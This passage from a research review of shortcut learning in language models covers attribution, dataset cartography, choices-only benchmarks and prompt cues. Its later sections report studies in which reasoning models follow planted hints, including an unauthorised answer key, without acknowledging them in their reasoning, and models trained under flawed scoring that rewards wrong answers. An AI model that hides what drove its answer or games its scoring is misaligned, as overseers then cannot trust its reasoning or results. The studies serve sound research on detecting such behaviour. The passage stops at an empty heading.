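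The shortcut degree seems to contain some useful information. The researchers retrained BERT to be less confident on examples with a high degree, and its accuracy on the part of MNLI that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong rose from 75.4% to 77.1%. When they assigned the same scores to examples at random, accuracy fell to 73.7% instead. But on HANS, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 58.0% with the real scores and to 55.3% with the random ones, so about half of that gain did not depend on which examples had high scores.

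### Attribution in current language models

Work from 2025 and 2026 does not show that attribution has become more reliable. The studies below use different tasks and measures, and their results cannot be compared with those of Bastings and colleagues, who planted cues in BERT and LSTMs. Several describe new problems with current models.

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues that attribution methods designed for classifiers do not carry over directly to models that write text. Each token such a model produces depends on both the prompt and the text the model has already written. Suppose a hint in the prompt leads a model to write a paragraph in favour of answer B, and then "B". The final letter may depend mostly on the paragraph, so the hint gets a low score even though it shaped the whole response. The paper uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for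 treating scores for the model's own text as an answer to a question about the prompt.

The paper also found that integrated gradients can fail on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. As the method moved from the baseline to the real input, the choice of parts changed abruptly, and the scores did not add up to the change in the output. Keeping the choice of parts fixed greatly reduced the error.

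Leave-one-out has a problem too, because deleting a token can leave an unnatural prompt. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, propose this score instead:

score(i) = log [ p(response | prompt) / p(response | prompt with token i unknown) ]

The denominator averages over every token that could stand in position i, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. This avoids leaving a gap in the sentence, but two redundant cues could still both get scores near zero. If the prompt contains the same hint twice, the response remains likely when only one copy is unknown.

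Outsiders can't compute gradients for models that companies offer only through an online interface. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, train a second model on a language model's prompts and responses to estimate which sentences of a prompt influenced a response. They describe these estimates as observational, not causal. Their method could assign a high score to a sentence that often accompanies a certain response without affecting it.

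Tests of training-data attribution have also contained a shortcut. *DATE-LM* (2025) examines benchmarks in which a method has to trace a fact in a model's output to the training text that supports it. The correct text often shared many words with the output, so a keyword search could do well without measuring the text's influence on the model. The paper adds a test designed to remove this advantage.

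Other researchers try to trace predictions to components inside the model. A sparse autoencoder, for example, breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each of which ideally corresponds to a recognisable concept. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested attribution to such features with pairs of texts that differed by one known edit. The AUROC for finding the change was 0.792 when the edit inserted sentiment words, but only 0.520, barely better than chance, when it deleted them. Zhou and colleagues had found a similar weakness with absent watermarks in images. This weakness matters for shortcuts because a model can also learn to rely on the absence of a cue, for example by treating the lack of a negation in a hypothesis as a sign of entailment.

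*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) shows that the scores of internal features can be misleading. It studies a model's ability to report that researchers have artificially added a concept to its internal activity, rather than shortcuts. The researchers ranked features by how strongly they directly pushed the model towards answering "Yes". Switching off the top 200 made no meaningful difference to how often the model detected the concept. Redundancy alone can't explain this, because copying the activity of these features into runs without an added concept produced almost no detections. But switching off fewer than 200 features that directly pushed *against* "Yes" reduced the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Someone who looked only at the features with the highest scores for "Yes" would have missed these.

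## Which test examples can a shortcut solve, and do models solve them that way?

Attribution methods are used to identify what produced a single prediction. Researchers can also score examples by how easily a model gets them right, or by whether it still gets them right when part of the input is missing. These scores help find examples that a shortcut can solve, meaning that a cue in the example is enough to give its gold label. But a model given the full input may not have used the cue. In the invented dataset with "nobody", a shortcut can solve all 900 contradictions, but only model B uses it. Model A gets the same answers by using both sentences.

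### Dataset cartography

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, score each training example by how a model's prediction for it develops during training. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), they record the probability pₑ that the model gives to the gold label. The mean over all E epochs is the example's confidence, and the standard deviation is its variability:

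confidence = (1/E) Σ pₑ

variability = √[ (1/E) Σ (pₑ − confidence)² ]

Three invented examples, each followed over five epochs, show the regions of the resulting map:

| Probability of the gold label after each epoch | Confidence | Variability | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | Easy to learn |
| 0.20, 0.70, 0.30, 0.80, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.23 | Ambiguous |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.08, 0.04, 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 | Hard to learn |

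Most of SNLI was easy for RoBERTa-large to learn, but many of the hard examples had wrong labels. A simple classifier used the model's confidence to flag suspicious examples. Two of the researchers relabeled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged examples, and found that 76% of the flagged ones were mislabeled or unclear, compared with 4% of the unflagged ones.

The ambiguous examples were the most useful for training. A model trained on the most ambiguous third of SNLI scored 92.2% on the SNLI test set, about the same as a model trained on all of SNLI (92.0%). It did better on a separate set of diagnostic NLI examples, scoring 63.5% against 61.8%. Each score is the best of three runs.

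Gardner and colleagues found a possible reason. They balanced the labels in the ambiguous SNLI examples, then applied their z-statistic to that set and to a random sample of SNLI of the same size. Far fewer words were associated with a label in the ambiguous set than in the random sample, and the reduction affected weak associations as well as strong ones like that of "nobody".

This result connects a score for single examples to a count over the whole dataset, which alone cannot identify the examples responsible for an artifact. The examples that were ambiguous for RoBERTa contributed much less to the artifacts than a random sample did. Two explanations fit the plot. RoBERTa may have learned the word cues, which would have made the examples that follow them easy. Or those examples may be easy for any reader, as when a worker writes "Nobody is in the park" to contradict a caption about a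 crowded park.

### Easy examples without shortcuts

Du and colleagues treated early learning as a sign of a shortcut when they calculated shortcut degrees. But a model can also learn an example early because it is simple. One of the easy examples in WinoGrande, a dataset where a model fills a blank with one of two options, is "We enjoyed the meeting tonight but not the play as the ___ was rather dull." The word "play" itself gives no clue that it is the answer, yet few people would hesitate to choose it. In SNLI, the examples with high confidence were the ones on which human annotators agreed most.

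*Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) gives similar evidence. Its filter removes test examples that are easy, that models have probably seen in training, or that closely resemble others. Filtering shrank the science benchmark ARC by 68.9% and left the ranking of models much the same. The researchers manually checked 100 examples removed as easy and could answer 97 without difficulty or with a simple web search.

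The opposite mistake is also possible. If a model follows a shortcut, it will have low confidence in the correct label of an exception, such as an entailment containing "nobody". The exception then falls in the same region as the mislabeled examples, so someone who deletes that region to clean the data may delete examples that could have taught the model not to rely on the cue.

### Pointwise V-information

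Confidence in the original maps comes from training examples, so it can rise because the model has memorised them. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, score held-out examples instead. They train two copies of a model such as BERT. One copy, g′, receives the inputs. The other, g, receives an empty input every time and can learn only how common each label is. The pointwise V-information (PVI) of an input x with gold label y is:

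PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

V is the family of models, and PVI depends on it because a text may contain information that a better model can use but BERT cannot. PVI is measured in bits. In SNLI, g gives each label a probability of about 1/3, so the second term is about −1.58. If g′ gives the gold label a probability of 0.95, the PVI is −0.07 + 1.58 = 1.51 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58. A probability of 1/3 gives a PVI of 0, and a probability of 0.10 gives −1.74. BERT starts to make wrong predictions when PVI falls to about 0.5 bits, which corresponds to a gold-label probability of 0.47, low enough that another label can be more probable.

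To look for artifacts, the researchers trained BERT on altered inputs and averaged the PVI over the SNLI test examples with each label:

| Input | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences | 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.31 |
| Both sentences, words shuffled | 1.13 | 0.98 | 1.22 |
| Hypothesis only | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Only the words that both sentences share | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
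| Premise only | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

The hypothesis alone gives BERT about half as many bits of information about the label as the full input, in line with the hypothesis-only baselines. Word order makes little difference, which is surprising for a task meant to test sentence understanding. The researchers also removed single words and measured how much worse BERT's predictions became for each label. Many of the words they identified this way in SNLI were ones that Gururangan and colleagues had found by counting, including "cat" for contradiction.

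Ethayarajh and colleagues warn against doing the same for a single example by comparing its hypothesis-only PVI with its full-input PVI and attributing the corresponding share of the answer to the hypothesis. The two scores come from different models, each trained to do well on the whole dataset, and may not be comparable for one example. For instance, shuffling the words lowered the average PVI but raised it for a neutral example about children running around a pole. That increase does not mean the correct word order had been hiding the label.

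PVI also can't show how a model reached its answer. One SNLI test example pairs a premise about a laughing woman with the hypothesis "The woman is not laughing", and its gold label is mistakenly "entailment". The example's PVI is −7.9, which means BERT gave "entailment" a probability of about 0.1%. That low probability is correct, but BERT could have produced it either by comparing the sentences or by relying on the word "not".

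### Multiple-choice questions without the question

Multiple-choice benchmarks allow a more direct test of whether a cue is enough to find the answer. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four language models only the answer options, after 5 to 25 demonstrations in the same format. They used ARC; MMLU, which covers academic subjects; and HellaSwag, where the task is to choose how a passage continues. The models significantly beat the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark. The largest margin was 33 percentage points, for Llama 2 on HellaSwag, where its accuracy was 58.5%. People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have helped.

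Balepur and colleagues tested three explanations. To check for memorisation, they kept the question but made all four options identical or blank, so a model could beat the baseline only by remembering the correct letter. The models hardly ever did, which rules out much use of remembered letters. But a model that remembered the text of the correct answer would also have failed, since the text no longer distinguished the options.

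Next, they asked the models to judge each option separately as true or false. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they were given all the options together, so they were probably comparing options, for example by picking the odd one out.

Finally, they had each model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, the models were about as accurate this way as when they answered from the options directly. The researchers examined 50 ARC cases that Llama 2 had answered correctly this way. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the invented question, and 42% of those questions had the same meaning as the original.

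### Cheap trick or sound inference?

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, argue that how a model answers correctly without seeing the question determines whether its success is a flaw in the benchmark or the model, as researchers have often treated it. They gave 12 newer models 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level SuperGPQA. Given only the options, all the models did better than random guessing, and GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC. Part of that score is luck, since GPT-5 would reach it by working out the answers to about 41% of the questions and guessing among four options on the rest.

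Letting the models reason before answering improved accuracy in at least 25 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when they saw the questions, but in only 15 when they didn't. The researchers read 180 of the reasoning texts for ARC. The models sometimes chose arbitrarily, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, they recalled facts, ruled out false statements (such as that rabbits eat mice) or tried to guess the question. Their guesses matched the original question 83% of the time when they chose the right answer, compared with 9% when they chose a wrong one.

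Choosing the messiest number is clearly a shortcut, but ruling out a false statement about rabbits hardly is, because it requires the knowledge that ARC is meant to test. Inferring the question is harder to classify. None of the inferred questions was identical to the original, but the researchers can't exclude that the models had seen the original questions in training and partly remembered them. They also treat the models' written reasoning only as soft evidence of what the models did.

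One ARC question asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that releases heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because the other items belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, Gemini chose the bottle. This is good evidence that its first answer came from a shortcut, but when given the question, Gemini might choose the engine because burning fuel releases heat.

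### BenchMarker

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turned this distinction into an automatic check for single questions. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 see only the answer options, choose one and guess the question. A language model then judges whether the guess has the same meaning as the original. BenchMarker flags a shortcut if the models, by majority vote, choose the right option but guess the wrong question. The judge agreed with human annotators on 82% of 271 questions.

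The check makes a large difference on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. The models could answer 83% of its questions from the options alone, but BenchMarker flagged only 6%. It flagged 12% of the questions in MMLU and 31% of those in HellaSwag.

A question can be flagged without containing a cue, because models can also guess the right answer by luck. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least two would choose the right one about 16% of the time. MMLU's 12% could therefore be largely luck, but HellaSwag's 31% is harder to explain by luck.

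Balepur and colleagues also gave ten models the full questions. If the models used shortcuts there too, they should have scored higher on the flagged questions than on the rest. Instead, averaged over 12 benchmarks, they scored 73% on the flagged questions and 77% on the rest. Removing the flagged questions did not change the models' ranking. The researchers contrast these results with a 2025 study by Gupta and colleagues, who found that accuracy fell after they removed every question that models could answer from the options alone.

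The two results are compatible, but neither shows whether models take shortcuts when they see the question. A question that a model can reconstruct from its options is probably easy, so removing such questions would lower accuracy even if no model used a shortcut. BenchMarker leaves them in the unflagged group, where they raise the average accuracy that the flagged questions are compared with. These questions make up about 77% of TruthfulQA. A fairer comparison would match flagged and unflagged questions for difficulty.

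### The same options with different questions

In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) apply Srikanth and Rudinger's objection to multiple-choice questions. They point out that a model that can answer without the question may still use it when it is there. To test this, they paired existing questions so that both had the same two options but different answers. For example, both questions in a pair offer "the sun" and "the rain", but the answer to one is "the sun" and the answer to the other is "the rain". A model that ignores the questions can score no better than 50%.

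They built 820 such questions from six commonsense datasets by looking for two questions where each one's correct answer is close in meaning to a wrong option of the other, so the wrong options remain plausible. Twelve models ranked almost the same on these questions as on the original datasets. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.88 with five demonstrations and 0.91 with ten, so only three or four of the 66 pairs of models changed order.

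Balepur and Rudinger conclude that none of the models got its rank mainly by relying on the options. The ranking supports this, because a model that relied on the options much more than its rivals would have dropped in the ranking. But the ranking would not reveal a shortcut that all 12 models used to a similar degree, since they could all lose accuracy and keep their order. The share of pairs with both answers right would be more informative. If a model sees the same options in the same order and answers both questions correctly, the question must have affected its choice.

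### Leaked outcomes in tribunal judgments

A cue can also be nearly enough to solve a whole task even though a trained model hardly needs it. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict whether a claim at the UK Employment Tribunal will be won, lost or otherwise resolved. The models read short summaries of the facts, which a language model had extracted from judgments written after the decision. A summary may therefore reveal the outcome, for instance by mentioning that a claim "was struck out".

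Two legal experts read the summaries for 1,128 test claims, and at least one of them saw a leak of the outcome in 289 (25.6%). All but one of the standard classifiers did better on these claims than on the rest. The exception counted only single words, so it could not detect phrases such as "judgment for claimant". These results would be expected if the classifiers used leaks, but summaries may be more likely to reveal the outcome in clear-cut cases, which would be easier to predict anyway.

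The researchers therefore took a classifier based on 5,000 three-word phrases and had a language model identify 200 that might reveal the outcome. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes:

| Classifier | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Trained and tested with all phrases | 62.27 |
| Trained with only the 200 suspected leaks | 56.07 |
| Trained with all phrases, tested with the leaks removed | 60.85 |
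| Retrained with the leaks removed | 61.62 |

The suspected leaks alone were enough to reach 90% of the full classifier's score and to beat the legal experts, who scored about 51 from the same summaries. But removing those suspected leaks from the test claims lowered the full classifier's score by only 1.42 points. Someone who saw only the second row could easily conclude that the classifier depended almost entirely on leaks.

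Leaks may still have mattered where they occurred, despite the small drop. Only about a quarter of the claims had one. If the whole loss fell on those claims, it would be roughly 5.5 points there, assuming that macro-F1 averages like accuracy. Leaks not on the list may also have stayed in the text and led to the same prediction.

The list is also doubtful. On a sample of 30 phrases, the language model agreed with a law professor about which were leaks only 53% of the time. One suspected leak was "unauthorised deduction from", part of the name of a common type of claim about unpaid wages. The parties know the type of claim before the hearing, and if such claims often succeed, a forecaster may reasonably use that fact. The 56.07 therefore probably overstates how well real leaks alone predict the outcome.

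## How is shortcut use measured in prompted and reasoning models?

Watson and colleagues could look for leaked outcomes because they had the summaries that their classifiers trained on. People who prompt a commercial model usually can't see its training data, so they can't count how often a cue appeared there with each label. They can count labels in a benchmark, but the model may never have trained on that benchmark. For example, a cue revealed the faulty step in 310 of Xu and Gao's 311 runs, but GPT-4.1 made little use of it. People can also count labels among the demonstrations in a prompt, but a prompt often has fewer than ten demonstrations. Most evidence about these models therefore comes from editing the input and checking whether the answer changes.

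Not knowing the training data also makes shortcuts harder to remove. Matton and colleagues average a model's predictions over edited inputs and prove that the best weights for this average depend on the training distribution. In general, nobody can work out these weights from the model and unlabeled test inputs alone.

### Cues planted in demonstrations

A model can pick up a shortcut from the prompt, without any change to its parameters. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, gave models four demonstrations of a task such as judging film reviews. They added a trigger, either the word "movie" or the sentence "This is a shortcut", to the end of each demonstration with one label, and then to test reviews with the other label. The accuracy of OPT-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, fell from 96% to 75% with the word and 62% with the sentence.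 On another set of film reviews, the word reduced GPT2-large's accuracy from 63% to 22%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Two controls support the conclusion that the models had linked the trigger to the label. When the trigger was only in the demonstrations or only in the test reviews, accuracy changed by a few points at most in nearly every case. The large drops occurred only when the trigger was in both.

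When a prompt contained eight demonstrations, a trigger in one of them caused a larger drop than a trigger in four. Label counts could not have predicted this. With two equally common labels, a word that occurs once has a z-statistic of 1 and a word that occurs four times with the same label has a z-statistic of 2, neither of which is strong evidence of an association.

Tang and colleagues also conclude that larger models rely more on such triggers, though the evidence is mixed. OPT-13B had the largest drop of the four OPT models in six of eight comparisons, but it had the smallest on product reviews with the sentence trigger. Among the three smaller models, the drop showed no steady trend with size.

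### Shortcut Suite

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested six kinds of cue in the NLI inputs themselves. For three of them they used HANS, in which the word-overlap rules give the right answer for half of the examples and the wrong one for the other half. For the others, they edited MNLI examples in ways meant to preserve the label. They added a phrase such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis, inserted "and red is red" or a similar phrase five times, or rewrote the premise in the style of the Bible. GPT-4 got these results without demonstrations:

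| Test set | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI | 85.6% | 81.3% |
| HANS, lexical overlap rule fails | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| HANS, subsequence rule fails | 73.5% | 61.3% |
| HANS, constituent rule fails | 80.0% | 94.0% |
| Added negation | 54.3% | 58.3% |
| Repeated phrase | 67.4% | 75.2% |
| Bible style | 70.0% | 69.3% |

Added negation lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 31 points, but some of that drop may not be due to negation. The repeated phrases contain no negation and still lowered accuracy by 18 points, so irrelevant text evidently also affects GPT-4's answers. A placebo edit, such as adding "and green is green" once to the hypothesis, would have separated the two effects.

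A model that gives every example the same answer uses no cue, but its HANS scores can look like total reliance on word overlap. Given three demonstrations, ChatGLM3-6B got 100% of the HANS examples right where the word-overlap rules work and 0% where they fail. But it scored only 35.6% on ordinary MNLI examples, about what it would get by always answering "entailment".

Yuan and colleagues found that having models reason before answering usually improved performance, while giving them demonstrations often reduced it. On examples where the constituent rule fails, three demonstrations reduced GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 40.2% to 9.3%. Demonstrations had similarly made GPT-3 rely less on the premises in MNLI.

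### The car wash question

These models are now several generations old, and current ones can draw such inferences almost without error. Newer studies look for misleading cues in other tasks. In February 2026, people on social media noticed that chatbots recommended walking to a car wash 50 metres away, even though the car has to be there to be washed. A short distance usually favours walking, and the models followed this cue.

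If a model answers "drive", it may have realised that the car is needed, or it may simply treat driving as the safe choice. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, distinguish these by asking a second question in which the constraint is missing, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card. Their dataset CORE-100 has 100 pairs of this kind. The versions differ by a few words at most, such as "lamp" instead of "couch", and the researchers kept only pairs for which people agreed that the change reversed the better choice. They define selectivity as:

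S = p(action the constraint requires | constraint present) − p(same action | constraint removed)

A model that ignores the constraint has a selectivity of 0, even if it gets every question with the constraint right. These are the results for four of the ten models:

| Model | Constraint present | Constraint removed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
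| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first when the constraint was present but fourth in the paired ranking. In 19 of the 100 scenarios, it usually chose the same action with and without the constraint, so its correct answers with the constraint present are no evidence that it took the constraint into account. The human scores are somewhat inflated, because the same ratings determined which scenarios to keep.

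All ten models applied constraints that didn't exist more often than they missed real ones. The first mistake is usually less serious. Someone who drives 50 metres for a gift card makes the drive unnecessarily but still gets the card, whereas someone who arrives at a car wash without the car can't get it washed.

Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven open-weight models. Each model's preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. The need for the car lowered that preference by a roughly constant amount at every distance. GPT-OSS-120B correctly chose driving at 100 metres, but only because its preference for walking was already weak. The researchers argue that if the need for the car governed a model's choice, its preference would be the same at every distance. This is a demanding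 standard, since a model could fully account for the need for the car and still rate walking 100 kilometres as even less plausible than walking 10 metres.

### Removing a cue and moving it

Two edits to the same cue can give opposite impressions of shortcut use. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) fine-tuned three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about common sense. Every answer in the training data was correct, but the label "(Reward: 5)" always appeared next to the correct option and "(Reward: 0)" next to the others. Real training data can contain similar annotations, such as quality ratings.

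When the researchers removed the annotations, the models still got an average of 72% to 78% of the questions right, which suggests they had learned the task. But when the researchers moved "(Reward: 5)" to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time. Models fine-tuned without annotations did so only 12% to 16% of the time. Models trained with a nonsense word, "Florp", in place of "Reward" learned the shortcut just as well. Adding an instruction to ignore the annotation made almost no difference.

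For two of the models, Jia and Wu compared the scores of the answer options on the same questions with and without the cue. On about 80% of the questions, the correct option scored highest without the cue, but the wrong option scored highest when the cue was next to it.

Removing the cue exposes the problem on some tasks. On mathematics questions, accuracy without the cue was 32% to 41% after training with a cue that was always right, compared with 81% to 87% after training with one that was right half the time. On ARC science questions, the same change in training lowered accuracy without the cue only from 91% to 86%, although it raised the rate of following a misplaced cue from 5% to 95%.

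A model can follow the annotation without having learned to do so from annotated data. One model, fine-tuned only on general instructions, had never seen an annotated question but still chose the marked wrong option 59.7% of the time. Someone who didn't know its training data could have wrongly attributed this to a cue in that data. Using the annotation may also have been reasonable, since a high score beside an option could be a user's way of indicating the answer.

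### How much weight does a cue deserve?

In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, Wu and Xiao (2026) had four current models read descriptions of two simulated patients and choose which to treat first. Some fields in the descriptions always helped predict a patient's risk. Others, the proxies, differed between two groups that the prompt never mentioned, and the researchers controlled how well these fields predicted risk. Some prompts also included 80 patients with known risk scores, which made it possible to calculate how much weight the evidence justified giving each field.

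Wu and Xiao replaced one patient's proxy values with the values that patient would have had in the other group. They measured reliance as the average change in the probability of choosing that patient, and did the same for a simple statistical model fitted to the 80 examples. When the proxies predicted nothing, the statistical model's average reliance was zero. Reliance was 21 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 25 for Qwen3.7-max and 29 for GPT-5.6 Terra.

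The researchers then made the proxies more predictive, until the statistical model's reliance on them reached 23 points. The language models' reliance hardly changed. DeepSeek's was 21 points at the end, close to the statistical model's, but only because it had relied on the proxies just as much when they were useless.

Accuracy did not show this, because it rose as the proxies became more predictive, just as it would if the models had learned to use them. To find out why it rose, Wu and Xiao took the choices the models had made with the weakest proxies and scored them against the correct ranking for the strongest ones. This change alone accounted for 12 of the 15 points that Qwen gained, because the correct answers had moved closer to the choices Qwen was already making.

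Part of the reliance came from how the prompt displayed the fields. Qwen's reliance on useless proxies was 26.8 points when the values appeared as "level 1" to "level 4", compared with 10.1 when arbitrary two-letter codes carried the same information. Reliance was higher with the level labels in all four models, although DeepSeek's difference could be due to chance.

A small average effect can hide a large one. In a test with real hospital records, replacing patients' insurance and admission categories changed Sonnet's choices by only 0.2 points on average. But changing the insurer from Blue Cross/Blue Shield to Medicaid, with the admission category fixed, changed them by 40.3 points, although the outcome rule justified a change of only 10.4. The average effect may be small partly because different replacements shifted choices in opposite directions.

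### Does the reasoning mention the cue?

A model's written reasoning may not mention the cue that changed its answer, so detecting shortcut use can still require editing the input. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a suggested answer could change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint and found that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

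Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each kind of hint, which always pointed to a wrong option. The five kinds of written hint produced 10,276 switches to the suggested answer. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as a judge, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. A second method first searched for telltale phrases and then asked three other models about the unclear cases:

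| Source of the hint | Switched answers | Acknowledged (Claude Sonnet 4) | Acknowledged (second method) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| An automated grader's expected answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

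The results for the professor's hint differ so much because the phrase search counted any mention of the professor's belief, while the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model can mention the professor and appear to work out the answer independently, but still have followed the hint.

Some of the switches may also have been accidental. A model can change its answer when the prompt changes in any way, and Young did not rerun the questions without a hint to see how often this happened. A sixth kind of hint, which only moved the target answer to the first position, produced 186 switches. If the hint about an earlier answer caused as many accidental switches, they would make up 29% of its 650 cases, and we would not expect the reasoning in those cases to acknowledge the hint.

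A model's acknowledgment rate also depends on how the hints are worded, so no single percentage describes how openly it reports its cues. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints that changed its answer in Young's experiment, almost twice the figure from 2025. But Young's hints were more explicit, the judging criteria were different, and the model may have changed in the meantime.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, used a stricter criterion. They gave 15 open-weight models cues about a user's preferences, such as political views, and checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to them. All 15 models recorded this less often, by 8 to 77 percentage points, when the cue came from a tool, such as an email search, than when the same text was in the user's message. People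 who test models only with hints in the user's message may therefore overestimate how much the reasoning reveals when a model works as an agent.

### What silence means

A cue may have influenced a model's answer even if the reasoning doesn't mention it. In *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), models often gave in to a user's wrong suggestion on knowledge questions even after reasoning. A keyword search flagged only 2 of 109 reasoning texts that led to such answers, and neither referred to the suggestion. Nine of the stored texts were incomplete, so a few mentions may be missing. At the last stage of one model's training, reasoning cut the rate of giving in from 90% to 1% on arithmetic, but only from 96% to 65% on knowledge questions.

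Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, added a misleading cue to medical questions, either false medical evidence or a bare assertion of a wrong answer. Among final responses that did not mention the cue, 61% to 88% chose the wrong answer it suggested when the cue was an assertion, depending on the model, but only 2% to 15% did when it was false evidence. The models' reasoning mentioned the cues in 81% to 98% of cases, more often than their final responses did.

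Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation that doesn't mention a hint may only be incomplete. They generated many reasoning texts for each question and estimated the probability that at least one of k texts mentioned the hint. For a small Gemma model and a hint attributed to a professor, this probability was close to 0.9 with 16 texts. For hints in metadata or visual markers, generating more texts made little difference to the probability.

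This gives little reason to trust any one text. If each text independently had a 13.4% chance of mentioning the hint, the probability that at least one of 16 would mention it is 1 − 0.866¹⁶, or about 0.9, but a person who read only one would usually see no mention.

Zaman and Srivastava have better evidence that reasoning text can affect the answer even when it does not mention the cue. When they replaced such text with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%. This does not show which cue shaped the text.

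Linzmayer and Elhadad tested that directly. They took 40 silent reasoning texts that had led to the suggested wrong answer, cut each one off at various points, and attached the beginning to the same question without the cue. The model then completed the answer 30 times from each point. Since the cue was gone, it could influence the answer only through the written reasoning. When the cue was false evidence, the probability of the wrong answer reached 50% about a third of the way through the typical text. When the cue was a bare assertion, it didn't reach 50% until 72% of the way through. They had no matching texts written without a cue, so part of the late rise may reflect how the model normally settles on an answer.

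### Answers settled too early

*When Confidence Rises Too Early* proposes a way to flag single answers without reading the reasoning. The method, ConfLens, interrupts the model after each reasoning step and forces it to answer. It then measures how concentrated the probabilities for the next token are, using negative entropy:

confidence = Σ p(token) log p(token)

ConfLens plots a model's confidence against its progress through the reasoning and uses the area under the curve as a score. Confidence is 0 if the model is certain of the next token and more negative the more uncertain it is. A high score means the model was confident early, as one would expect if it already had the answer from a shortcut.

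The researchers tested three kinds of shortcut in mathematics and code. In the first, a professor supplied the answer in the prompt. In the second, models trained on prompts that contained the answer in a less obvious form, such as the question's number. In the third, training rewarded certain wrong answers, such as any number divisible by 5. The ground truth for the first two was whether a correct answer became wrong without the hint. For the third, it was whether an answer passed the flawed scoring but failed the correct one. The table gives the range of AUROC across three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters:

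| Shortcut | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's hint | 0.78–0.83 | 0.64–0.71 |
| Less obvious hint | 0.86–0.94 | 0.69–0.77 |
| Flawed scoring | 0.90–0.95 | 0.70–0.77 |

In the flawed-scoring test, every shortcut answer was wrong and every other answer was right, so the high AUROC may partly reflect a difference between careless and careful answers, whatever the reason for the carelessness. The mathematics questions were also difficult. On easy questions, a model may be confident from the start because it knows the answer.

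The detector did worst on the professor's hint, a bare assertion of the kind that Linzmayer and Elhadad found acts late. The two results are compatible because ConfLens interrupts the model while the hint is still in the prompt, so the hint can make the model confident before its reasoning shows any influence.

It is unclear how well ConfLens would detect an unfamiliar shortcut. It can calculate a score without the right answer, but the researchers chose the threshold for flagging an answer using validation data with known shortcuts. Someone who does not know what shortcut to expect has no such data.

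### Predicting sensitivity before the answer

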